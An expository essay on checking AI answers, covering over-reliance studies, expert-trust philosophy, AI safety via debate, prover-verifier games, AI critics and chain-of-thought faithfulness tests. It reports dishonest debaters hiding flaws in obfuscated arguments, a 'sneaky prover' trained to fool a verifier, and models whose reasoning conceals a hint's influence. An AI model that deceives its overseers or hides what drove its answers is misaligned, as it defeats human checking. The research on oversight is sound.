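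But everyone in the study had access to the documents, so it can't show how people would have behaved without them. Participants could also choose "more research" without doing any, which probably made them more willing to turn down a verdict than they would be at work. Explanations did reduce checking somewhat, since 83% of participants without one opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the documents less.

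People who see the evidence may still judge it badly. In one study, researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy. By that standard, a document citing a made-up trial of 4,000 patients would also seem trustworthy.

### Which mistakes readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which kinds of faulty reasoning people notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, and an AI system's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some arguments intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

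| Change to the argument | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Even readers asked to look for errors missed most of the omissions. Since 15.5% also reported an error where there was none, some who seemed to notice a missing step may have been objecting to something else. Other participants may have thought, sometimes rightly, that the missing step was too obvious to need stating. Readers could find a contradiction on the page, and they could check an invented detail against the picture, but most readers of a chatbot's answer can't make that comparison. So people probably notice an invented court case or drug trial less often than 66.3% of the time.

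AI checkers also struggled to spot missing steps. Six models caught 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. When asked specifically about omissions, the models caught up to 90%, but they also found fault with half of the intact arguments. When Park and colleagues examined the six models' own unaltered arguments, omissions were the most common error.

They also varied the tone. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of arguments with cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording such as "definitely". Tone made no significant difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The error-reporting rates appear to include the intact arguments, since they are lower than the average for the three kinds of flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to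 report errors in any argument, rather than worse at telling good arguments from bad.

People who reported an error in a flawed argument rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact arguments. People may also look less hard for faults in an argument when they agree with its conclusion, and on moral questions they have no answer key to correct them. Trust and agreement were very closely related in this experiment, and both tended to be higher when people reported fewer errors.

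### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations sometimes make people more critical of AI advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit, so an explanation should lead more people to check, and reduce over-reliance, only if it makes checking easier. They found such reductions in experiments where people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes gave wrong advice. Solving a difficult maze takes a long time, but people can quickly trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall.

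Suppose that 20% of a system's answers are wrong, that acting on a wrong answer wastes half an hour, and that checking would catch every mistake. Checking then prevents an average loss of six minutes per answer. A fifteen-minute check isn't worthwhile, but it becomes so if an explanation cuts it to two minutes. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, the average loss is a minute and a half, which is less than even the two-minute check takes. Some over-reliance in these experiments may therefore be reasonable, especially when participants lose little by being wrong.

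This account explains why passages helped more than an AI system's explanation of the same article. The passages made the evidence easier to find, but readers of the explanation could check it only against the article, which they didn't have. The account also explains why more people opened documents on the same screen than clicked on links. After reviewing about 18 studies, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, concluded that the more reliable improvements came from features that made answers easier to verify, such as sources. They suggest that an explanation may instead make an answer feel complete.

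Making an argument easier to read doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. Numbered steps and plain language make an argument easier to read, but they didn't help the AI raters find mistakes in school arithmetic. Being able to check each step easily also doesn't help much in finding a missing one. To find an omission, a reader needs some idea of what the argument should contain, which usually means knowing the subject or trying the problem first.

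An explanation also doesn't have to describe how the system reached its answer. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's usefulness to people from its faithfulness to the model's actual process. Faithfulness matters to someone trying to understand or predict the model, but much less to someone who only wants to check an answer.

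Together, the experiments suggest that readers benefit most from reasons they can compare with something other than the system's word, such as a passage, a calculation or a picture. The experiment with ChatGPT suggests that an explanation can most help or harm readers who know little about the subject. Readers who can already judge the answer, like the maths students, gain much less. Almost any kind of support may be enough for a simple fact, but readers need the full source to check a summary or a list.

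Most participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professionals checking their own work may do better. Telling readers to be careful is probably not enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, people caught more of an AI system's errors when they were given descriptions of where it tended to fail. For example, a reader who knows that a system often gets doses wrong can look up the dose first.

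## Claims too hard for the reader to check alone

Some claims rest on more evidence than any one person could examine. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a physics article by 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the article.

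Hardwig concludes that people can rationally believe something without evidence for it if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. He thinks it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because laypeople who investigated alone would do it worse than the experts. If the physicists' results count as knowledge, either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the community knows it. Hardwig leaves that choice to his readers.

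The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and with an AI system it may not. Hardwig calls people experts because of the sustained inquiry behind their views, whether or not the views are true. A physicist who reports a result has nearly always done the work to get it, but a chatbot that claims to have compared twelve trials may have compared none. A reader who couldn't judge the comparison might still be able to tell from a log of the system's searches whether it opened the twelve reports. If it did, the reader has some reason to think there was an inquiry behind the answer, though a weaker one than following the reasoning would give.

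### Two experts who disagree

Deferring to experts doesn't help when the best of them disagree. Hardwig thinks a layperson must then suspend belief or settle the question on grounds that aren't rational. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He asks how novices, who can't rely on their own opinions about a subject, could be justified in trusting one expert over a rival. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

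Arguments can help novices in two ways. Novices who see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion have what Goldman calls direct justification. Those who can't judge the argument itself may still be able to tell who argues better. If Adams answers every objection Brown raises, while Brown leaves several of hers unanswered, novices can reasonably infer that Adams knows more and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification.

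Indirect justification works badly with chatbots because they can produce a rebuttal to almost anything, whereas a person who has no answer often goes quiet or changes the subject. Goldman considered quick, smooth replies a doubtful sign of expertise even in people, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. In chatbots, such replies are no better evidence of expertise than expert-sounding prose.

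Test scores are the closest thing an AI system has to credentials. A medical degree is informative partly because people who pass the exams can usually also do related things the exams don't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. It isn't safe to assume this of an AI system, which may pass the same exams and still misread a chart.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can find out whether a chatbot's owner sells the product in question, but it is harder to find out what the chatbot's training rewarded. If it rewarded approval, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the chatbot may favour whatever answer its user seems to want. Chatbots from rival companies could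 share that bias, so comparing their owners wouldn't reveal it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Today only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. An AI system can build a record in the same way, but only on questions whose answers eventually become clear. An old version's record also may not apply to a new one.

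Most of these methods assess the experts rather than the question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle the question themselves, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. But an expert can sometimes make a question easy enough for a novice to settle, as the chatbot did by giving the factors of 8,051.

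### When checking is easier than finding

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes only a few minutes. The reader confirms that it keeps the digits printed in the puzzle and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Factorisations and formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, but with a formal proof someone must also check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

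A small change to a claim can make it harder to check. If a chatbot claims that a sudoku has only one solution, its completed grid doesn't prove this, and the reader may have to search for another.

A long design, such as a complex program, can also be too hard for a reader to check alone. An input that crashes the program proves that it has a fault, but a successful run doesn't prove that it has none. If the program has 50 on/off settings, testing every combination at a million per second would take about 36 years.

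A reader can check the figures behind a forecast but not the outcome. Someone who hears that a bank will fail within five years can examine its accounts, but may have to wait five years to learn whether the forecast was right, and must decide where to keep their savings before then. A philosophical thesis may have no agreed test. One counterexample would refute the claim that lying is always wrong, but philosophers who disagree about the claim will often disagree about whether a particular lie was wrong.

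In the sudoku and the program, though, a mistake is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it. A reader who can't search for mistakes could therefore use a second AI system with an incentive to find them.

### How a debate narrows a question

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and the developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

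One of their examples is counting primes, and a small version shows how it works. Suppose a system called Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, while her opponent, Bob, knows there are 25. The judge doesn't want to test every number, so Alice must state how many primes are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99. Her two figures have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that range, and so on.

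| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88 to 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 to 93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After six challenges, Alice has committed to the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 13. The judge only had to add small numbers and check one number at the end. If Alice had given the correct count each time, Bob would have had no false figure to point to. Even a dispute about the primes below a trillion would take only about 40 challenges.

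Irving and colleagues use this idea to show how powerful debate is in theory. A judge who can only do quick calculations can answer some questions alone, and more if someone proposes an answer that is quick to check. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, because real debaters won't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms.

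*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function will return the wrong value. The first system traces the calculation to a library (ready-made code that the program uses) and cites the library's documentation. Its opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

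The debate ends well only because the person can look up the version. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob beat Alice because he could count the primes in any range. But suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The smaller factor lies in the range below the number's square root. Alice says there is no factor in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false because the number has failed a Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't show where the factor is. To reach it by repeatedly halving the range, he would have to guess the correct half nearly 1,000 times in a row, and his chance of doing so is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

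Bob could show the judge the failed trial instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the general difficulty as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard parts, so that neither side can find the flaw even if both know there is one. The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because that would mean rejecting sound arguments too. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

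One response is to stop narrowing the question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debate rules that let the honest side win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters then have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

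The 2025 proposal keeps the narrowing but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If exactly one of her 1,000 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give every subclaim a probability of 99.9% and still reject her conclusion. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know which of his figures to challenge.

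An honest Alice could have trouble for the same reason. If all 1,000 subclaims are true, each of Bob's figures is off by only 0.1 percentage points, which gives her very little to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.

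A chain of 1,000 independent steps isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An argument is more stable if its conclusion follows from any six of ten independent pieces of evidence, because lowering the probability of each piece from 90% to 89% leaves the conclusion more than 99% likely. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that a stable argument exists whenever the truth has enough independent evidence behind it, but they don't claim to know how often that happens in practice.

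If an honest prover has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even though it is true. This seems the better error to make when accepting a false claim could do serious harm, but the method would rule out many long chains of reasoning. A proof assistant can check some of those, but only mathematical ones.

An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that human judges will get the last, small question right.

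### What happened when people judged debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debates between people. The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. The debaters had the story, argued for different answers and could show them quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

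In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Human judges without help saw neither the arguments nor the quotations, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from having two opposing sides.

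The single expert in the earlier experiment is a fairer comparison, but that expert was an unusually bad source. Someone whose chatbot is right 95% of the time would do better to accept its answers than to judge debates with 84% accuracy, though they would have to know how reliable the chatbot was.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including maths, coding and logic, with AI systems as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, results against the unaided judge were mixed. Debate seems to have been most useful in these experiments for passing information to the judge.

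In the 2025 paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged contested factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19, more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from one AI adviser.

In a less encouraging study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to each read one AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as extra length, unnecessary jargon or fallacious reasoning. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the typical effect may be smaller.

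People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. So they agreed with the first speaker 59% of the time even when that speaker was wrong. Overall they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But they used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every debate about a given story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

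The study doesn't show that debate made people less accurate, because nobody judged the stories without a debate. The researchers also made the task hard by using the innocent character readers most often thought guilty as the wrong suspect. Each side gave only three speeches and couldn't introduce new evidence in the last. The judges had to weigh two whole cases, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to narrow the dispute to something the judge could easily settle.

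People who explained their verdicts mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may mean it helps to look for facts that don't depend on either side's rhetoric, but some stories may also have had clearer physical evidence.

### Answers written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model to play a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. Then they trained the verifier again on the new solutions and repeated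 the process.

The verifier became harder to fool over time. People with limited time to check also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a checker. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method can therefore produce a system whose mistakes are unusually hard for people to spot, depending on which behaviour the developers reward.

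Making solutions easier to check also meant the model solved fewer problems, which the researchers call a legibility tax. A model they rewarded only for correct answers solved more, but its solutions could become harder to follow.

Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy to make answers easier to check depends on how readers use them. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, but a reader accepts 60% of its wrong answers. A more checkable model is right 80% of the time, but the reader accepts 20% of its wrong answers. The reader accepts 95% of the right answers from both. Out of 100 questions, the reader accepts about 86 right answers and six wrong ones from the more accurate model, and 76 right answers and four wrong ones from the more checkable one. The more accurate model is probably better for a pub quiz, and the more checkable one for doses of medicine.

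Like any training that rewards correct answers, this method works only on problems that developers can mark.

### AI systems as checkers

Readers can also ask one AI system to check another's work. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that AI critics found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, though the critics also invented some. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

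A bug that a critic reports is often easy to confirm. It is harder to know what to conclude when the critic finds nothing wrong. Goldman's account of agreement between experts applies here. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. If a source claims H, a critic's agreement is further evidence for H only if

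P(critic agrees | source claims H, H is true) > P(critic agrees | source claims H, H is false).

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A good critic endorses 76 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, so 95% of the answers it endorses are right. A bad critic endorses the same 76 right answers but 19 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the chatbot 95 times out of 100, but only 80% of the answers it endorses are right, the same share as without a critic. Goldman calls an adviser like the bad critic a "non-discriminating reflector".

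David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not always true. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru after seeing fifty of his predictions come true, since that follower's agreement is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Similarly, a company might train a critic to imitate another model because that model did well in tests. The critic's agreement would then be some evidence of the model's general quality, but it would not help a reader pick out the model's wrong answers.

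AI systems seem to share many mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers look plausible to almost everyone, in which case a human checker could miss the same mistakes.

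A critic's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will check a particular source. It might catch 16 out of 20 mistakes by one chatbot but only 1 out of 20 by another that was trained on text similar to its own. A better test is to give the critic a mix of answers from the source that the reader already knows to be right or wrong, and see whether it can tell them apart.

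## Trusting a source on claims nobody has checked

Someone might test a critic on answers they already know to decide how far to rely on it for claims they can't check. People judge doctors and newspapers in much the same way. But a successful check mainly supports the claim that was checked, and may be much weaker evidence for the source's next claim.

Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be right about primes 98% of the time or 60% of the time. The reader should then be 79% confident in any one of its answers. The chatbot answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and that 8,053 is prime. The reader multiplies the factors and becomes practically certain of the first answer. This success also raises the probability that the chatbot is the more accurate kind from 50% to 62%, but that raises the reader's confidence in the second answer only from 79% to 84%.

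After ten successful checks, the reader could be 98% confident in the next unchecked answer. This is a track-record inference, which means trusting a source's unchecked claims because its checked claims turned out to be true. It works here because of the assumption that the chatbot is equally good at all questions about primes. If it were good at finding factors but poor at recognising primes, ten correct factorisations would be no evidence that it was right about 8,053.

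### Five ways to judge a source

Magnus considers five ways in which people decide whether to believe a claim they find online, and argues that each fails, or only partly works, with chatbots. One is authority, which leads people to believe an established source more readily than a shady one. He thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for the truth. That reason is not enough, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth either and can still be trusted. But authority also depends on how a source deals with its mistakes. Magnus notes that Wikipedia changed its policies to make it harder to introduce misinformation, and he doubts that chatbot companies would want to make comparable changes.

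Magnus rejects style as a reason to trust a claim because chatbots write like experts whether or not they are right. Plausibility is more useful, but only for rejecting claims. ChatGPT once told him that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong because the name includes Rudner and Douglas. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that can be reason enough to believe it, at least if little depends on it. Magnus thinks this doesn't hold for a chatbot, which gives no warning when it is only guessing.

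Another method is sampling, or consulting several sources and believing only claims found in more than one. Asking several chatbots adds little if they share mistakes. Magnus asks why a reader who also consults traditional sources should consult the chatbot at all. One answer is that it can save the reader a search by naming a relevant drug trial in ten seconds, even if the reader then relies on the published trial rather than the chatbot.

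### Where a source's reliability runs out

The remaining method, which Magnus calls calibration, is the track-record inference. A reader who knows part of a subject checks that the source gets that part right, then trusts it on the rest. This usually works with an ordinary expert, because it would be a coincidence if the expert's reliability ended exactly where the reader's knowledge did. For example, a visitor who knows the east of a city and finds that a taxi driver never takes a wrong turn there can expect the driver to know the west too.

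His counterexample also involves the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. The thesis is related to inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly in 2023, it answered that it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, it could give a pretty good answer and then several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A careful reader would have tested the chatbot on inductive risk first, which made a false answer about the thesis more likely.

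A chatbot may become unreliable just where the reader can no longer check it, because readers mostly know the parts of a subject that many people have written about, and a language model learns those parts best too. Kalai and colleagues' result about facts that appear only once in the training text supports this explanation.

Human experts have gaps in the same places, but they often know about them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that competent adults can compensate for their weaknesses, as when a student who gets a D works harder, while AI systems fail in ways that are harder to anticipate.

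The objection still seems to apply, even though ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2023. In curl's November 2026 figures, Anthropic's scanning service was right in 91% of its reports that something was wrong with the code, but right in only 11% that the problem was a vulnerability, which is an adjacent question about the same lines of code. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) likewise describes systems that do impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on adjacent ones, and warns that professionals may not notice when a system has moved from one to the other. Much of this literature relies on a field experiment with management consultants, first reported in 2023, in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Newer models have surely moved the boundary between the tasks AI does well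 and those it does badly, but it is less clear that they have made that boundary easier to see.

Even a very simple system can be accurate on some inputs and badly wrong on others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small neural networks that learned to predict events in an artificial task. Their predictions were almost perfect on naturally occurring data, with an error less than a thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set. On specially constructed histories, their probabilities were off by as much as 25 percentage points. Tests on natural data alone would not have revealed these errors.

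### Why averages flatter an uneven source

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are questions it can answer correctly, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else. The planks sag more when the pylons are further apart. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their time on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

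In the full model, the pylons stand at random points along a line and the correct answer varies unpredictably between them. The gap around a randomly chosen question is, on average, twice as long as the average gap. The user's expected error is also twice the estimate from a test that weights every gap equally.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Everyone is safer but still spends 80% of their time on the long spans. Gans thinks this helps explain why test scores can improve while surprising failures continue. Users who can see the pylons do much better, because they can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Most users have to learn where the pylons are from experience, and he shows that this is slow when questions can differ in many ways. This is a theory, and real questions don't lie along a line. But it shows why readers should test a system on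 a random sample of the questions they will ask, which includes the long spans as often as they will meet them.

### Spot checks

Suppose a chatbot summarises a hospital's records in 5,000 claims, and an auditor checks 100 at random and finds no errors. If 3% of the claims were wrong, the probability of finding no errors would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. In general, when a random sample of *n* claims contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, provided *n* isn't too small.

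| Claims checked | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Three per cent of 5,000 is 150, so the summary could contain well over a hundred errors even though the auditor found none in her sample of 100. The 3% limit assumes that she recognises every error in the sample. If she misses one in five, the limit rises to 3.7%, and if she misses three in five, it rises to 7.4%.

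A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular kind of claim. Suppose 90% of the claims are dates, which are always right, and 10% are doses, of which one in five is wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, and a random sample of 100 claims has a 13% chance of containing no errors. If the auditor draws such a sample, she can correctly conclude that the overall rate is below 3%, but applying that figure to the doses would be a serious mistake. Her sample contains only about ten doses, and from ten correct doses she can conclude only that their error rate is below 26%. If she checked 100 doses separately, she would almost certainly find errors.

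### Which claims to count

The auditor's conclusion covers only the finished list of claims she sampled from. There is no such list for a chatbot's next answer. Earlier answers may differ from it in the model, the topic, the wording of the prompt or the date, so the reader has to decide which ones are similar enough to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Suppose a reader has checked 1,000 of a chatbot's answers and found them all correct. Of these, 200 were about medicine, 60 of those were about doses, and 12 of those came from the current version. Counting all 1,000 puts the error rate below 0.3%, while counting only the last 12 puts it below 22%. The larger group gives a more precise estimate, but most of its answers are less relevant to a new answer about doses. The reader can't choose between the groups using statistics alone, because the choice depends on whether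 the new version differs from the old one on doses.

Magnus concludes that a single percentage for how often chatbots are right makes little sense. A company may adjust its model even between major updates. If a chatbot stops giving a wrong answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer. Asking new questions of the same kind can help a reader tell which happened.

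A system's reliability can also depend on where it is used. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which analysed cancer patients' data and recommended treatments. It succeeded in the United States, although he notes that many claims about it were reportedly exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán describes such systems as locally reliable. A hospital in Seoul would have learned more about whether to trust Watson by testing it on fifty of its own patients than from its results on thousands of American ones.

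### Claims that training could not mark

Even a large and careful sample can mislead if it includes only claims that someone can check. Developers can reward a model for correct answers only when they can check those answers. A model trained this way might learn to be right in general, or it might learn to be right where there is an answer key and only look right elsewhere. Its record on questions with an answer key would be the same in either case.

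Suppose a reader thinks two possibilities are equally likely: either the model is right 95% of the time on everything, or it is right 95% of the time on questions that developers can mark and 60% of the time on others. A thousand correct answers to questions developers can mark would leave the two possibilities equally likely, so the reader should still be only 77.5% confident in the model's answer to a question they can't mark.

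Some evidence suggests that rewarding one quality can damage another that nobody measures. Wen and colleagues' models became more persuasive without becoming much more accurate. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that training with rewards only for correct answers made models' stated reasoning 10 to 14 percentage points less faithful, while their accuracy held up. Neither result shows how accurate the models were on questions with no answer key, where accuracy is difficult to measure because there are no reference answers to compare against.

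Readers may still be able to check answers to some questions that the developers couldn't mark. A parish historian can ask about a church whose records have never been online and check the answers against those records. A company can ask for forecasts, wait a year, and compare them with what happened. Correct answers to such questions would be evidence that the model's accuracy extends beyond its training. They wouldn't do much to show that it is accurate on questions that nobody will ever be able to check, such as whether a pension policy is fair.

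### Stated reasoning as an argument and as a report

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers can use this reasoning as an argument for the answer or as evidence of how the system reached it, which some readers hope will show whether the system can be trusted next time. Suppose a chatbot explains that it found the factors of 8,051 by noticing that the number is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The argument is sound, and a reader can check it in a minute. It would be just as sound if the chatbot had remembered the factors from a textbook and made up the explanation afterwards.

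The explanation would then be false as a report of how the chatbot got its answer, which matters to someone who wants to know whether the chatbot will be right about 9,991. A system that looks for differences of squares will find that 9,991 is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103, while one that only remembers the answer for 8,051 may not.

Reasoning that faithfully states what led to an answer isn't enough for trust, because the method it reports may be bad. Faithfulness also isn't a good sign that a particular answer is right. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured unfaithfulness by how much each step depended on earlier text that it didn't logically need. Greater unfaithfulness went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but its connection with correctness was weak or inconsistent.

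### How faithful the reports are

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting something that influences the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted features such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert, or a pattern in which options were correct in earlier examples. These features swayed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

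In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models by adding one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's own guess or what looked like a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six hints on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer would therefore usually miss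 the hint's influence, even when the preliminary reasoning mentioned it.

A later LessWrong post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, reports tests of thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had said that its recent models no longer followed such hints enough for the tests to be useful. The post found that they still did, though less often than older models, and less often when the hint was wrong. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint they had followed than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that the models sometimes got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The gap is mildly encouraging, since readers most need the warning when the hint is wrong. But the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them.

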